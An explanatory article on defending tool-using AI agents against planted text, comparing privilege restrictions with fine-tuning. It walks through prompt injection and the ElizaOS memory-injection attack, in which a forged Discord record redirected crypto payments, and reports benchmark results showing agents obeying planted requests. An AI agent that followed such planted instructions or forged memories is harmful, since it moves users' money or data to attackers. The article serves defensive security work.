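# Restricting privileges or fine-tuning the model: the dispute over how to defend tool-using AI agents

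## How tool-using agents work and where a defence can sit

A language model takes in text and produces text. A tool-using agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and lets it call tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "transfer funds" that ordinary software carries out at the model's request. Developers sell agents that write code, sort mail, book travel and trade cryptocurrency. Most of these agents read text written by strangers, so an attacker who can place text where an agent will read it may be able to redirect the agent's next action without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

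Developers and security researchers disagree about how to defend agents against planted text. Some would use ordinary software outside the model to restrict what the agent can do, while others would train the model further until planted text no longer affects its behaviour. Judging between these approaches requires knowing how a request becomes an action, which a small payment can illustrate.

### One payment, from request to record

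Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice that arrived this morning. The agent has one tool that searches the user's email and another that transfers money out of the user's account.

The program around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model sees when it decides what to do. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this. The program collects standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, and gives each message a role that indicates its priority (a developer's message outranks a user's). OpenAI's server combines these into one prompt and converts it into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes.

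The model generates either a final answer or a tool call from these tokens. A tool call is one request to run a tool, with an operation name and arguments, which are the values the tool needs. Here the first call names the email search as its operation and gives "plumber invoice" as its argument. The call is only text in a fixed format. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The developer's code reads the arguments, runs the search and returns the results.

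The program appends this result to the context and runs the model again. The context now contains the invoice, which is for £240, payable to a certain account. The model's second call requests the transfer and specifies a recipient, an amount and a payment reference. The model copied these values from an email that someone other than the user wrote.

The model receives the bank's confirmation as another tool result, writes a message reporting the payment, and the loop stops. Codex includes earlier messages and tool calls in the prompt for the user's next request, and replaces them with a summary when the conversation gets too long. Other agents store their history in a database and fetch it in later sessions. An agent making next month's payment may therefore take the account number from a stored note, which is why some attackers plant false records in the database (memory injection).

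In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) write the same loop in symbols. The context at step $t$ is $c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$, where $p_t$ is the user's prompt, $d_t$ is outside data such as the invoice, $k$ is fixed background knowledge, and $h_t$ is the stored history. The model $M$ gives each possible sequence of actions a probability, $P(a \mid c_t) = M(c_t)$. The agent takes the most probable sequence, $a_t$, and the outcome feeds into the next context, $c_{t+1} = F(c_t, a_t)$. An attacker needs to alter only one of the four components, because $M$ takes in all of them together.

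### Why planted text can work

In the simplest applications, the developer's program joins its instructions $p$ and the outside data $d$ into one string, and the model computes a single function of that string, which *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes as $F(p \,\|\, d)$. Chat models add tags that divide the string into roles. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the tag on tool results marks outside content that the model should use but never obey. But the tag is part of the same string, and they found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, regardless of its tag.

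Databases had a similar weakness that programmers learned to fix. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for a name or an address. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database the command and the values separately, so it never runs a value as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this separation cannot be made inside a language model. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes instructions from data.

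Indirect prompt injection exploits this. The attacker plants text in outside content so that an agent reading it acts for the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on their own test applications. They also listed ways to deliver the text, such as leaving it on a web page that a search will retrieve, emailing it to the victim, or hiding it from human readers on a page the model still reads. In the payment task, the attacker might send a doctored invoice. If the model follows the planted text, it may request a second transfer that the user didn't ask for, or it may request the transfer the user wanted but with the attacker's account number in the recipient argument.

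Labels and warnings help somewhat. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, and lists stronger forms of separation as open research. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability. That forecast is unproven, but anyone who deploys an agent today has to plan for some planted text getting through.

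### The confused deputy and least privilege

Computer security had a name for this problem, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

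The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's request, and could not show which one it was using for a given write. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities in the strict sense, tokens that each identify one file and authorise the holder to write to it. A user would pass the compiler a token for the output file but could not pass one for the billing file, because he had none.

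A payment agent is in much the same position because it holds the user's authority over a bank account while it reads a stranger's email. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could repair the compiler, but David C sees no equivalent repair for the model and so advises developers to constrain the system's actions with safeguards that don't use a language model.

Such safeguards usually start from the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also advised designers to refuse access by default and state the conditions for granting it. An allow list does this by naming the approved operations, recipients or websites,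 and the software refuses everything else.

Hardy's case shows that least privilege doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions a program needs. If Tymshare had limited the compiler's permission to the statistics file, the bills would have survived. But a user could still have wiped out the statistics by naming that file as the place for debugging output. The compiler needed permission to write to the file to do its job, just as an agent that pays bills needs permission to make payments.

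### Seven places for a defence

A developer can intervene at several points between the user's request and the bank's confirmation.

| Place | In the payment task | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations exist | The agent has no tool for closing the account | Ordinary code |
| Who may call them | Only the account holder's request can start a transfer | Ordinary code |
| Which arguments they take | Transfers go to saved payees only, up to £500 | Ordinary code |
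| Where the data came from | An account number from an email cannot become a recipient | Ordinary code that tracks the source of each value |
| The sandbox around the program | Commands cannot touch files outside one folder | Ordinary code, often the operating system |
| Human approval | The user sees recipient and amount before the money moves | Code enforces the pause, a person decides |
| The model itself | The model disregards text planted in the invoice | The model's judgement |

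Limits on which tools the agent may call, and for whom, are operation-level limits: they apply whatever the arguments. An argument-level limit restricts the values a permitted call may carry. A data-flow limit restricts which sources may determine an argument, or which destinations may receive a piece of data. All of these, and the sandbox too, are forms of privilege restriction, the general term for limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model. (Some writers say "capability limit", in a looser sense than Hardy's.)

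A check written in ordinary code gives the same verdict however persuasive the invoice is. But a rule that permits transfers also permits a transfer to the attacker, unless another rule distinguishes the attacker's account from a legitimate one. Rules that examine one call at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions, each of which the agent was entitled to take, as Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. For example, reading a private file and posting a message are each harmless alone, but an agent that does both can leak the file by including it in the message.

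Where a defence can sit also depends on whose code runs the tools. When the developer's own program runs them, it can inspect every call first. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer usually sees those calls only afterwards, along with their results. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools from outside servers must provide their own protection. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* documents a ready-made loop, but tells developers to write the loop themselves if they want a human to approve calls.

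Some measures that look like enforcement work only if the model complies. For example, an instruction in the prompt never to pay unknown accounts depends entirely on the model's judgement. By contrast, Codex describes its sandbox in the model's context, but the sandbox itself blocks prohibited actions, even if the model ignores the description.

David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule reduces a model's privileges to those of a party while the model processes that party's information. Software can enforce this, but in the payment task it would also stop the legitimate payment, because the agent has just read the plumber's email and the plumber has no right to move the user's money. The user would have to confirm the transfer, or the developer would have to write a more precise rule.

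Working on the model itself usually means fine-tuning. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during its initial training on general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting the weights to make the desired outputs more probable. In a fine-tuning defence, the examples include contexts with planted content, and the desired output does the user's task and ignores that content. In the notation of Patlan and colleagues, fine-tuning changes $M$, whereas a privilege restriction leaves $M$ unchanged and blocks some of the actions it selects. The trained model can take account of the whole situation, including things no rule-writer foresaw. But its outputs are still probabilistic, so fine-tuning can make it unlikely to obey the attacker but can't block an action outright, as code can.

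### How researchers measure a defence

Three measures recur in the evidence. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks the agent completes correctly during an attack.

Utility under attack can differ from 100% minus the attack success rate, because an agent can resist an attack and still fail to do the user's task. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts against the payment agent. In 70 the agent pays the plumber and nobody else, in 10 the attacker gets money, and in 20 the agent stops without paying anyone. The attack success rate is 10% and utility under attack is 70%. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would complete none of the user's tasks.

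Much of the evidence comes from one test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings with working tools and made-up data: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
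|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking case, the user wants the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The attacker plants text in data that the agent will read while doing the task. A short program then checks the state of the simulated bank to see who got paid. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because text that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

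*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) already calls AgentDojo a standard framework. AgentDojo has also grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings, so scores from different years may not come from the same test.

The mix of test cases matters even more when the defence is a restriction. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple restriction on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model chose the tools it would need before it read any outside data, and had no others for the rest of the task. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%, largely because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. In 17% of the cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. This defence would presumably have done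 worse on a test with more payments and fewer summaries.

An attack success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. AgentDojo approximates this by running several attacks on each case and counting the defence as having failed if any of them works. This is a much weaker test than facing an attacker who studies one defence for weeks.

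Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, raise the more basic objection that existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo, mostly set tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. This inflates the scores of defences that keep outside content from influencing the agent's decisions. The prompt doesn't fully specify the plumber's invoice task, because the agent has to get the account number from the email. The original AgentDojo also left out users who give an agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context, so its scores provide little evidence about text that stays in the agent's history and could affect a later payment.

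## The ElizaOS attack and the exchange between its developer and the researchers

ElizaOS is open-source software for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and talk to people on social media. In March 2025, researchers at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation planted a false record in the history of an ElizaOS agent, redirecting a payment that the agent later made on request. Shaw Walters, ElizaOS's creator, responded that the people who run agents can place controls on payments. Atharv Singh Patlan, the lead co-author of the researchers' paper, answered that controls based on a user's role would not stop the attack.

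### Keys and memory in ElizaOS

A developer builds an ElizaOS agent from several parts. Clients connect it to services such as X and the chat service Discord. A character file gives the model its standing instructions and a personality, and plugins supply the tools. One plugin gives the agent a wallet on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is called ether (ETH). According to Patlan and colleagues, ElizaOS bots managed more than $25 million in assets in early 2025. Nobody can reverse a blockchain payment, so the owner immediately loses any money the agent sends by mistake.

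Spending from a wallet requires its private key, a secret number. ElizaOS kept this key, along with the access tokens for other services, out of the model's context. When the model requested a transfer, the plugin used the key to make the payment. An attacker who misled the model therefore couldn't make it print the key, but could still make it request a payment. The plugin was much like Hardy's compiler, which held a permission and used it on whatever file the user named.

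ElizaOS had no such separation in its memory. It stored conversations from all users and applications in one external database. This history survived restarts, and plugins regularly received parts of it as context. Two other crypto agents, Zerebro and Game by Virtuals, have a similar memory. Patlan and colleagues explain that ElizaOS's sharing was deliberate and especially useful in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups whose members typically pool money and vote on how to use it. An agent serving a DAO can remind one member of what the others decided last week. But every member who could read the shared history could also write to it, and neither ElizaOS nor the model checked who had really written a stored line.

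### A stranger's reply moves real money

For the first demonstration, the researchers connected an agent to an X account, where it was to post and respond to replies, and gave it a wallet on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose coins are worthless. One reply asked the agent, in a single ordinary sentence, to send 0.001 ETH to another account, and it did. The researchers then repeated the request for the main Ethereum network, where ETH has real value, and the agent again sent 0.001 ETH. No software checked whether the person replying was entitled to the money.

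In the milder 2026 conference version of the paper, Patlan and colleagues report that ElizaOS by default blocks many simple injections and records them, which can make it more resistant to an identical second attempt. Their main text no longer includes the real-money transfer. The early demonstration is good evidence that such a theft was possible, but little evidence of how often one would succeed.

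The researchers also found a simple repair, which was to mark replies from X as outside data and tell the model not to act on anything inside the marks. This stopped the attack unless the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS had saved that transfer in the shared history, and the model apparently took the stranger's request as another transfer of the same kind. No instructions that the researchers gave the model on X prevented this. An attacker might therefore get the same result by adding a forged transfer to the history.

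### A planted record changes where the money goes

Memory injection plants false records in an agent's stored history. It works only if the attacker can get text written into memory and the system later loads that text back into the context. An attacker who has broken into the database can write to it directly. Patlan and colleagues focus on an indirect route, in which the attacker only sends the agent a message and the agent stores it as part of its normal record-keeping.

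In the second demonstration, the attacker messaged the agent on Discord. Most of the message imitated the format in which ElizaOS stored past conversations. This forged passage made it appear that an administrator had ordered all transfers to go to one address, and that the agent had agreed and already handled a transfer this way. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only that question, so its reply gave no sign of the attack, but ElizaOS saved the entire message.

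The same agent ran an account on X, where it used the same history. When an X user asked it to send 0.001 ETH on Sepolia to one address, it sent the coins to the attacker's address instead. The request was genuine, and the agent made a transfer as asked, but the attacker had changed one argument, the recipient, which makes this a case of parameter poisoning.

In the notation introduced earlier, the attacker's message arrives at step $s$ as part of the prompt $p_s$, and the agent stores it. When the agent loads its history at a later step $t$, it gets

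$$h'_t = h_t \oplus m$$

where $h_t$ is the genuine history, $m$ is the forged record and $\oplus$ means inserting one into the other. The attack succeeds if the altered context $c'_t$ makes the attacker's chosen action $a^*$ the most probable one under $P(a \mid c'_t)$. The current prompt $p_t$ and the outside data $d_t$ are both clean, so a filter that inspects only those will find nothing wrong. An ordinary prompt injection usually has to take effect at step $s$, when a filter or a person may be watching for it. A memory injection works best if nothing visible happens at that point.

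In the published screenshots, the Discord message is timestamped 8:59 p.m. on 4 March 2025 and the request on X 9:00 p.m. The demonstration therefore shows that a planted record can cross from one platform to another, but not that it would still work a week later. Patlan and colleagues argue that the contamination persists, because the database survives restarts and ElizaOS always reloads recent history. How long a record counts as recent presumably depends on how busy the agent is and how its developer has configured it.

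The agent also named the substituted address in its public reply. An attentive user could have noticed, but the agent didn't wait for approval and reported the transfer complete less than half a minute later. In an illustration at the start of the 2026 version, the user gets no such clue. The forged record raises the leverage on a copied trade to fifty, which multiplies the possible losses, but the agent tells the user only that it is copying the trade.

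The researchers also wrote a false standing instruction directly into the database behind the Cosmos Helper Agent, an ElizaOS plugin for another family of blockchains. A valid transfer on a test network then went to the attacker's address. Database access is harder to get, although many ElizaOS bots keep their data with online storage services. The 2026 version omits direct database attacks from its experiments because they assume a more powerful attacker.

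### What Walters and Patlan claimed

Walters and Patlan responded to each other on the news site Ars Technica in May 2025, and Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* relays the exchange. Walters said an agent's administrators can add controls that require validation and authentication before the agent makes a payment. He granted that the research raises questions about agents that gain more control over the computers they run on.

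The design of ElizaOS supports his first point. The model never holds the wallet key. It calls a plugin to make payments, so a developer can add software that checks who requested a payment and blocks requests from strangers. This check would have stopped the first demonstration, in which anyone replying on X could ask for money.

His concession fits the same reasoning. A payment plugin performs a few known operations, so the developer knows where to put the check. An agent that can run any command on a computer may have many ways to reach the same result, and the developer would have to guard all of them.

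Walters described what administrators can do, which is a weaker claim than saying that ElizaOS protected payments by default. His statement, as Tech Brew reports it, also does not specify what the validation would examine. This matters for the second demonstration because checking the person asking and checking the recipient would produce different results.

Patlan replied, "Our attack is able to counteract any role-based defenses." He explained that the planted record has no effect until someone requests a transfer, and then it changes the destination. When the administrator makes the request, "the money will be sent to the attacker".

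His argument follows from how role-based limits work. A role-based limit is an operation-level limit, in effect a function $g(u, o)$ that returns "allow" or "refuse" for a user $u$ and an operation $o$. The memory injection changes only the recipient, which is not an input to $g$, so the result stays the same. However strictly an administrator assigns roles, at least one user must be allowed to make transfers if the agent is to make any, and the attacker can wait until that user makes one.

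Patlan and colleagues do not report testing the attack against a role check. Patlan infers the claim from how the attack works, and the inference is sound for limits on who may make transfers. But "any" is too broad, because roles can also control which memories the agent loads. If the agent loaded only messages written by administrators when handling an administrator's request, a stranger's record from Discord would never reach the context, provided that the software identified its writer correctly. The paper similarly recommends strict isolation of memory and checks on its integrity.

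Patlan also did not say that a limit would fail if it checked the recipient, and both versions of the paper acknowledge that a hard-coded list of approved addresses would confine transfers to those addresses. The two men's statements are therefore compatible. Patlan is right that checking the requester's role is not enough, but Walters may also be right that validation protects payments, if it covers the recipient.

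The researchers object that the address list would be cumbersome for users who often pay new addresses, and that an attacker might find a way to alter it or trick the user into approving a bad entry. They also suggest that plugins could ask users to confirm risky actions by email or phone, but they call manual confirmation a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. They report no experiments with either defense. They prefer to train the model to understand its financial responsibilities, and they had early fine-tuning results to support this approach.

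*When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a plain-language account of the paper by d'Oleire Uquillas, published by Princeton's AI Lab, has a different emphasis. He calls hard-coded rules, such as requiring the user's approval in real time before any money moves, the best protection currently available. He reports that asking for confirmation helped little in the researchers' tests, because the agent would ask permission while still proposing the attacker's address. In those tests, an instruction told the model to seek confirmation. A confirmation screen controlled by ordinary software could show the user the actual recipient, but the user would still have to notice that it was wrong.

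### ElizaOS and the researchers since the exchange

ElizaOS released version 2 in the week of 26 May to 1 June without an official announcement, then announced it in a July newsletter that listed secure-enclave processing of transactions among the new features (ElizaOS, 2025). A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that other programs cannot normally read, so it can help keep a wallet key secret. It does not by itself detect a wrong recipient, so a protected key can still authorise a payment to an attacker.

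According to ElizaOS's later *Complete Developer Guide*, agents can manage users' roles and permissions, and a component gives the model role information as context. That information alone doesn't block any action. The guide doesn't show a rule that restricts transfers to a particular role.

ElizaOS's wallet documentation, *EVM Plugin*, is more explicit. It warns that the plugin sets no spending limits and carries out any action the model selects. It advises developers to consider a separate wallet with limited funds, which caps the loss whatever the model does. It also tells them to configure the agent's character carefully, but that only gives the model instructions.

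Sample code in ElizaOS's *Developer Guide* shows that "validation" can involve few checks. The code checks that the agent has a wallet configured, and the model then reads the recent messages and picks out the amount, the token and the recipient. The code sends the money if the recipient is a well-formed address, a check that an attacker's address would also pass. The sample doesn't check who is asking or compare the recipient with an approved list, though a developer could add both checks before the line that executes the transfer.

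This documentation doesn't rule out stricter controls elsewhere in ElizaOS or in a particular company's agent, but it leaves much of the security work to whoever deploys the software. In Tech Brew, Himanshu Tyagi, a co-founder of Sentient, advised companies to choose frameworks that others have audited or studied more closely, and added that such auditing is at a very early stage.

Planted text can still enter the documented memory system. The *Complete Developer Guide* describes an agent that saves each incoming message before deciding whether to respond, so even a message it ignores enters its history. Operators can remove a planted message from memory by deleting it on the platform. However, a separate step extracts and stores "facts" from conversations, and a forged claim might remain among them after the original message is deleted.

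In the 2026 version, Patlan and colleagues extend their objection from limits on who may act to limits on which tools the agent has. They write that filtering the available tools is also ineffective, because the attack changes the parameters of tool calls and ties the false record to the user's own task. They also want the system to verify where stored records came from before it authorises any action. Ordinary software outside the model could do that, so even the researchers who prefer training are asking for a form of restriction.

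## The case for restricting what an agent may do

Developers who favour privilege restriction assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what a fooled agent can do. If a payment agent has no tool for closing accounts, an attacker can't make it close one. If ordinary code blocks transfers above £500, no explanation in an email will get a £501 transfer through. If the agent can reach only an account holding £1,000, even an attacker who fully controls the model can't take more than that. The developer doesn't have to predict how the attacker will word the attack, whereas a filter or a trained model has to work on wording nobody has seen before.

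This reasoning holds only if every action passes through the check, because a rule gives no protection if the agent has another route to the same result. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that agents can discover weaknesses in the controls around them and escape from a sandbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

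### How often models misuse their privileges

Restricting an agent's privileges would matter less if models reliably refused to misuse their tools. Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (March 2026), using working tools instead of the simplified ones in most benchmarks. Their test environment, GrantBox, connects an agent to ten servers with 122 tools for managing cloud infrastructure, email, files and other resources. The servers run in an isolated container, which the researchers can rebuild after an attack does damage.

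A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason that fitted the setting. The researchers ran every ordinary request five times, planting a different malicious request in the outside content each time, for a total of 500 attacks on each model in each of two agent designs. The designs were ReAct, in which the agent chooses its next tool after seeing the last result, and Plan-and-Execute, in which it first writes a complete plan and uses it as a guide.

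| Model | Attack success rate, ReAct | Attack success rate, Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning before acting helped every model except DeepSeek-V3. The models were somewhat more cautious about irreversible damage and sometimes asked for confirmation, but attacks meant to disrupt infrastructure still succeeded against the planning agents in 68% to 83% of cases. Because Zhang and colleagues deliberately added no defences, their results show how little the models restrained themselves, but not how many attacks a particular limit would have blocked.

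### Three accounts of what restriction can achieve

On its strongest reading, Walters's reply to the ElizaOS researchers implies that the risk no longer matters once suitable controls are in place. The claims in three more developed accounts of restriction are weaker.

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", is mainly concerned with stolen data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is named for a combination of three features: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant text that tells an agent with all three to fetch the private data and send it out. Loading an image from a web address may be enough to send it, because the address can contain the stolen data.

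Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops each attempt with probability 0.95, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. Willison therefore advises removing one of the three features altogether, usually outside communication, since an agent can often remain useful without it.

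OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Willison welcomed it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement. Planted text can still enter the context and distort ChatGPT's answers, but the attacker has fewer ways to get data out. Walters spoke of validating payments, whereas Willison would remove an ability. He claims only that this prevents data theft, and it wouldn't stop a payment agent from paying the wrong person.

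Tests of newer systems partly challenge Willison's argument. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested Claude Code's auto mode, which screens the coding agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. None of 720 attack attempts, drawn from 72 scenarios, succeeded against three recent Claude models. In a separate study, auto mode would have blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused the dangerous command they were shown. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation and points to the 11% of dangerous commands it would have missed. He also doubts that it could stop an agent from running a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as a routine step. The 720 failed attempts are good evidence that such agents now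 resist many attacks, but they don't show how much damage a different attack could do if it worked, and Willison wants restrictions that limit that damage.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta but covers more kinds of harm. It permits an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
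- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" includes moving money, so the payment agent has all three properties. It reads a stranger's invoice, has access to a bank account and makes transfers. Under Meta's rule, it must not run without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its owner by sending a spam message. The developer could remove [A] by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove [B] by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer could remove [C] by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The assistant keeps its sending tool either way, so Meta counts a tight enough limit on a tool's arguments as removing the property.

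An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The order matters because the agent may have read planted text while browsing, so it must have no way to send data out once it can access private data.

Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions. It says the rule makes the risk less severe, which is a weaker claim than the strong reading of Walters's position. Even when developers follow the rule, a user may approve a bad action without reading the warning, and a fooled agent may give false answers. Meta also tells developers to apply least privilege, since an agent with only two properties can still have far more access than it needs.

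The NCSC's position is the most pessimistic. David C, who doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, tells designers to estimate the damage as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has added safeguards, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model. Walters assumed that agents would make payments and asked how to protect them, but David C's reasoning implies that some agents should never have the payment tool. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. Each call that a restriction blocks can therefore serve as an early warning.

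The NCSC repeated much of this advice in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it co-wrote with agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They describe a procurement agent with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's minor tools can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also distinguishes access from authority, noting that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

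### Progent: checking each tool call against a policy

A developer who accepts least privilege still has to decide which calls to permit. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a small language for writing these decisions as a list of rules, called a policy, and a program that enforces them. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, under conditions on its arguments, and can specify what happens when Progent blocks a call. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a pattern in text.

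Leaving out the instruction for blocked calls, a rule for the payment agent might look like this, with names standing in for account numbers:

```
allow send_money
when { recipient in [plumber, landlord] and amount ≤ 500 }
```

Suppose a forged record leads the model to request a transfer of £240 to an attacker. Progent collects the rules for `send_money` and puts any "forbid" rules at the top so that they take priority. It then substitutes the requested values into each rule's conditions. The amount passes, but the recipient isn't on the list, so this rule doesn't allow the call. If no other rule does, Progent blocks the call by default. It then sends the model the reason, with an instruction to continue with the user's task. The same request with the plumber's account number would go through unchanged. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always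 gets the same result.

The right policy depends on the task, and few users would write a new one for every request. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the model reads any outside data. As the agent works, the model can propose updates. For instance, it might find a colleague's Slack name through one tool call and limit later messages to that person. The model decides whether an update may be needed without seeing the latest tool result, but it has to read that result to draft the new policy, and text planted there could mislead it.

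Progent guards against this by comparing the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. Progent accepts a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. Lowering the payment limit from £500 to £300 meets this condition. Raising it to £5,000 doesn't, because a transfer of £501 to the plumber would become possible, so the change requires approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. Only 6% of the updates in their AgentDojo tests were expansions.

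They ran those tests with GPT-4o as both the agent's model and the policy writer:

| Policy setting | Attack success rate on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that Progent largely preserved utility, with or without an attack. Its limits also helped models that already resisted planted text, reducing the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model fine-tuned to resist such attacks. Developers therefore have some reason to use both kinds of defence.

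In the test that produced the 1.0% result, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so monotonic confinement gave no protection. Security depended partly on the planted text not misleading the policy-writing model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for this dependence, and adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The solver addresses the first criticism only if someone reviews the expansions or the developer sets Progent to refuse them all. Automatic refusal produced a slightly lower attack success rate than automatic approval. Even with automatic approval, three attacks aimed at the update process increased the rate only marginally.

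Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer a travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They say Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task requires. The same problem can arise with the plumber's invoice. If the policy writer takes the approved account number from a doctored invoice, the rule will allow payment to the attacker.

### Spending limits in wallets for agents

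Cryptocurrency wallet providers already sell similar controls. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets developers write wallet policies with rules that check a transaction's destination, value and network. The software goes through the rules in order, applies the first one that matches, and rejects the transaction if none does.

Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* gives an example with two rules. One accepts transactions of up to 1 ETH to any recipient, and the other accepts up to 2 ETH if the recipient is on an allow list. These rules would block a transfer of 1.5 ETH to an unlisted address but allow one of 0.5 ETH. They would also allow the 0.001 ETH transfer that the ElizaOS agent sent to the wrong address. A developer who wants to prevent that redirection needs a stricter policy, such as the one Coinbase documents that permits transactions only to listed addresses.

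A limit on each transaction doesn't limit the total, because an attacker can make the agent pay repeatedly. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes an additional cap on what an agent can spend in one session. Let $m$ be the limit per transaction, $n$ the number of transactions, $S$ the session cap and $W$ the wallet's balance. The attacker's gain $L$ in one session then satisfies

$$L \le \min(nm,\ S,\ W).$$

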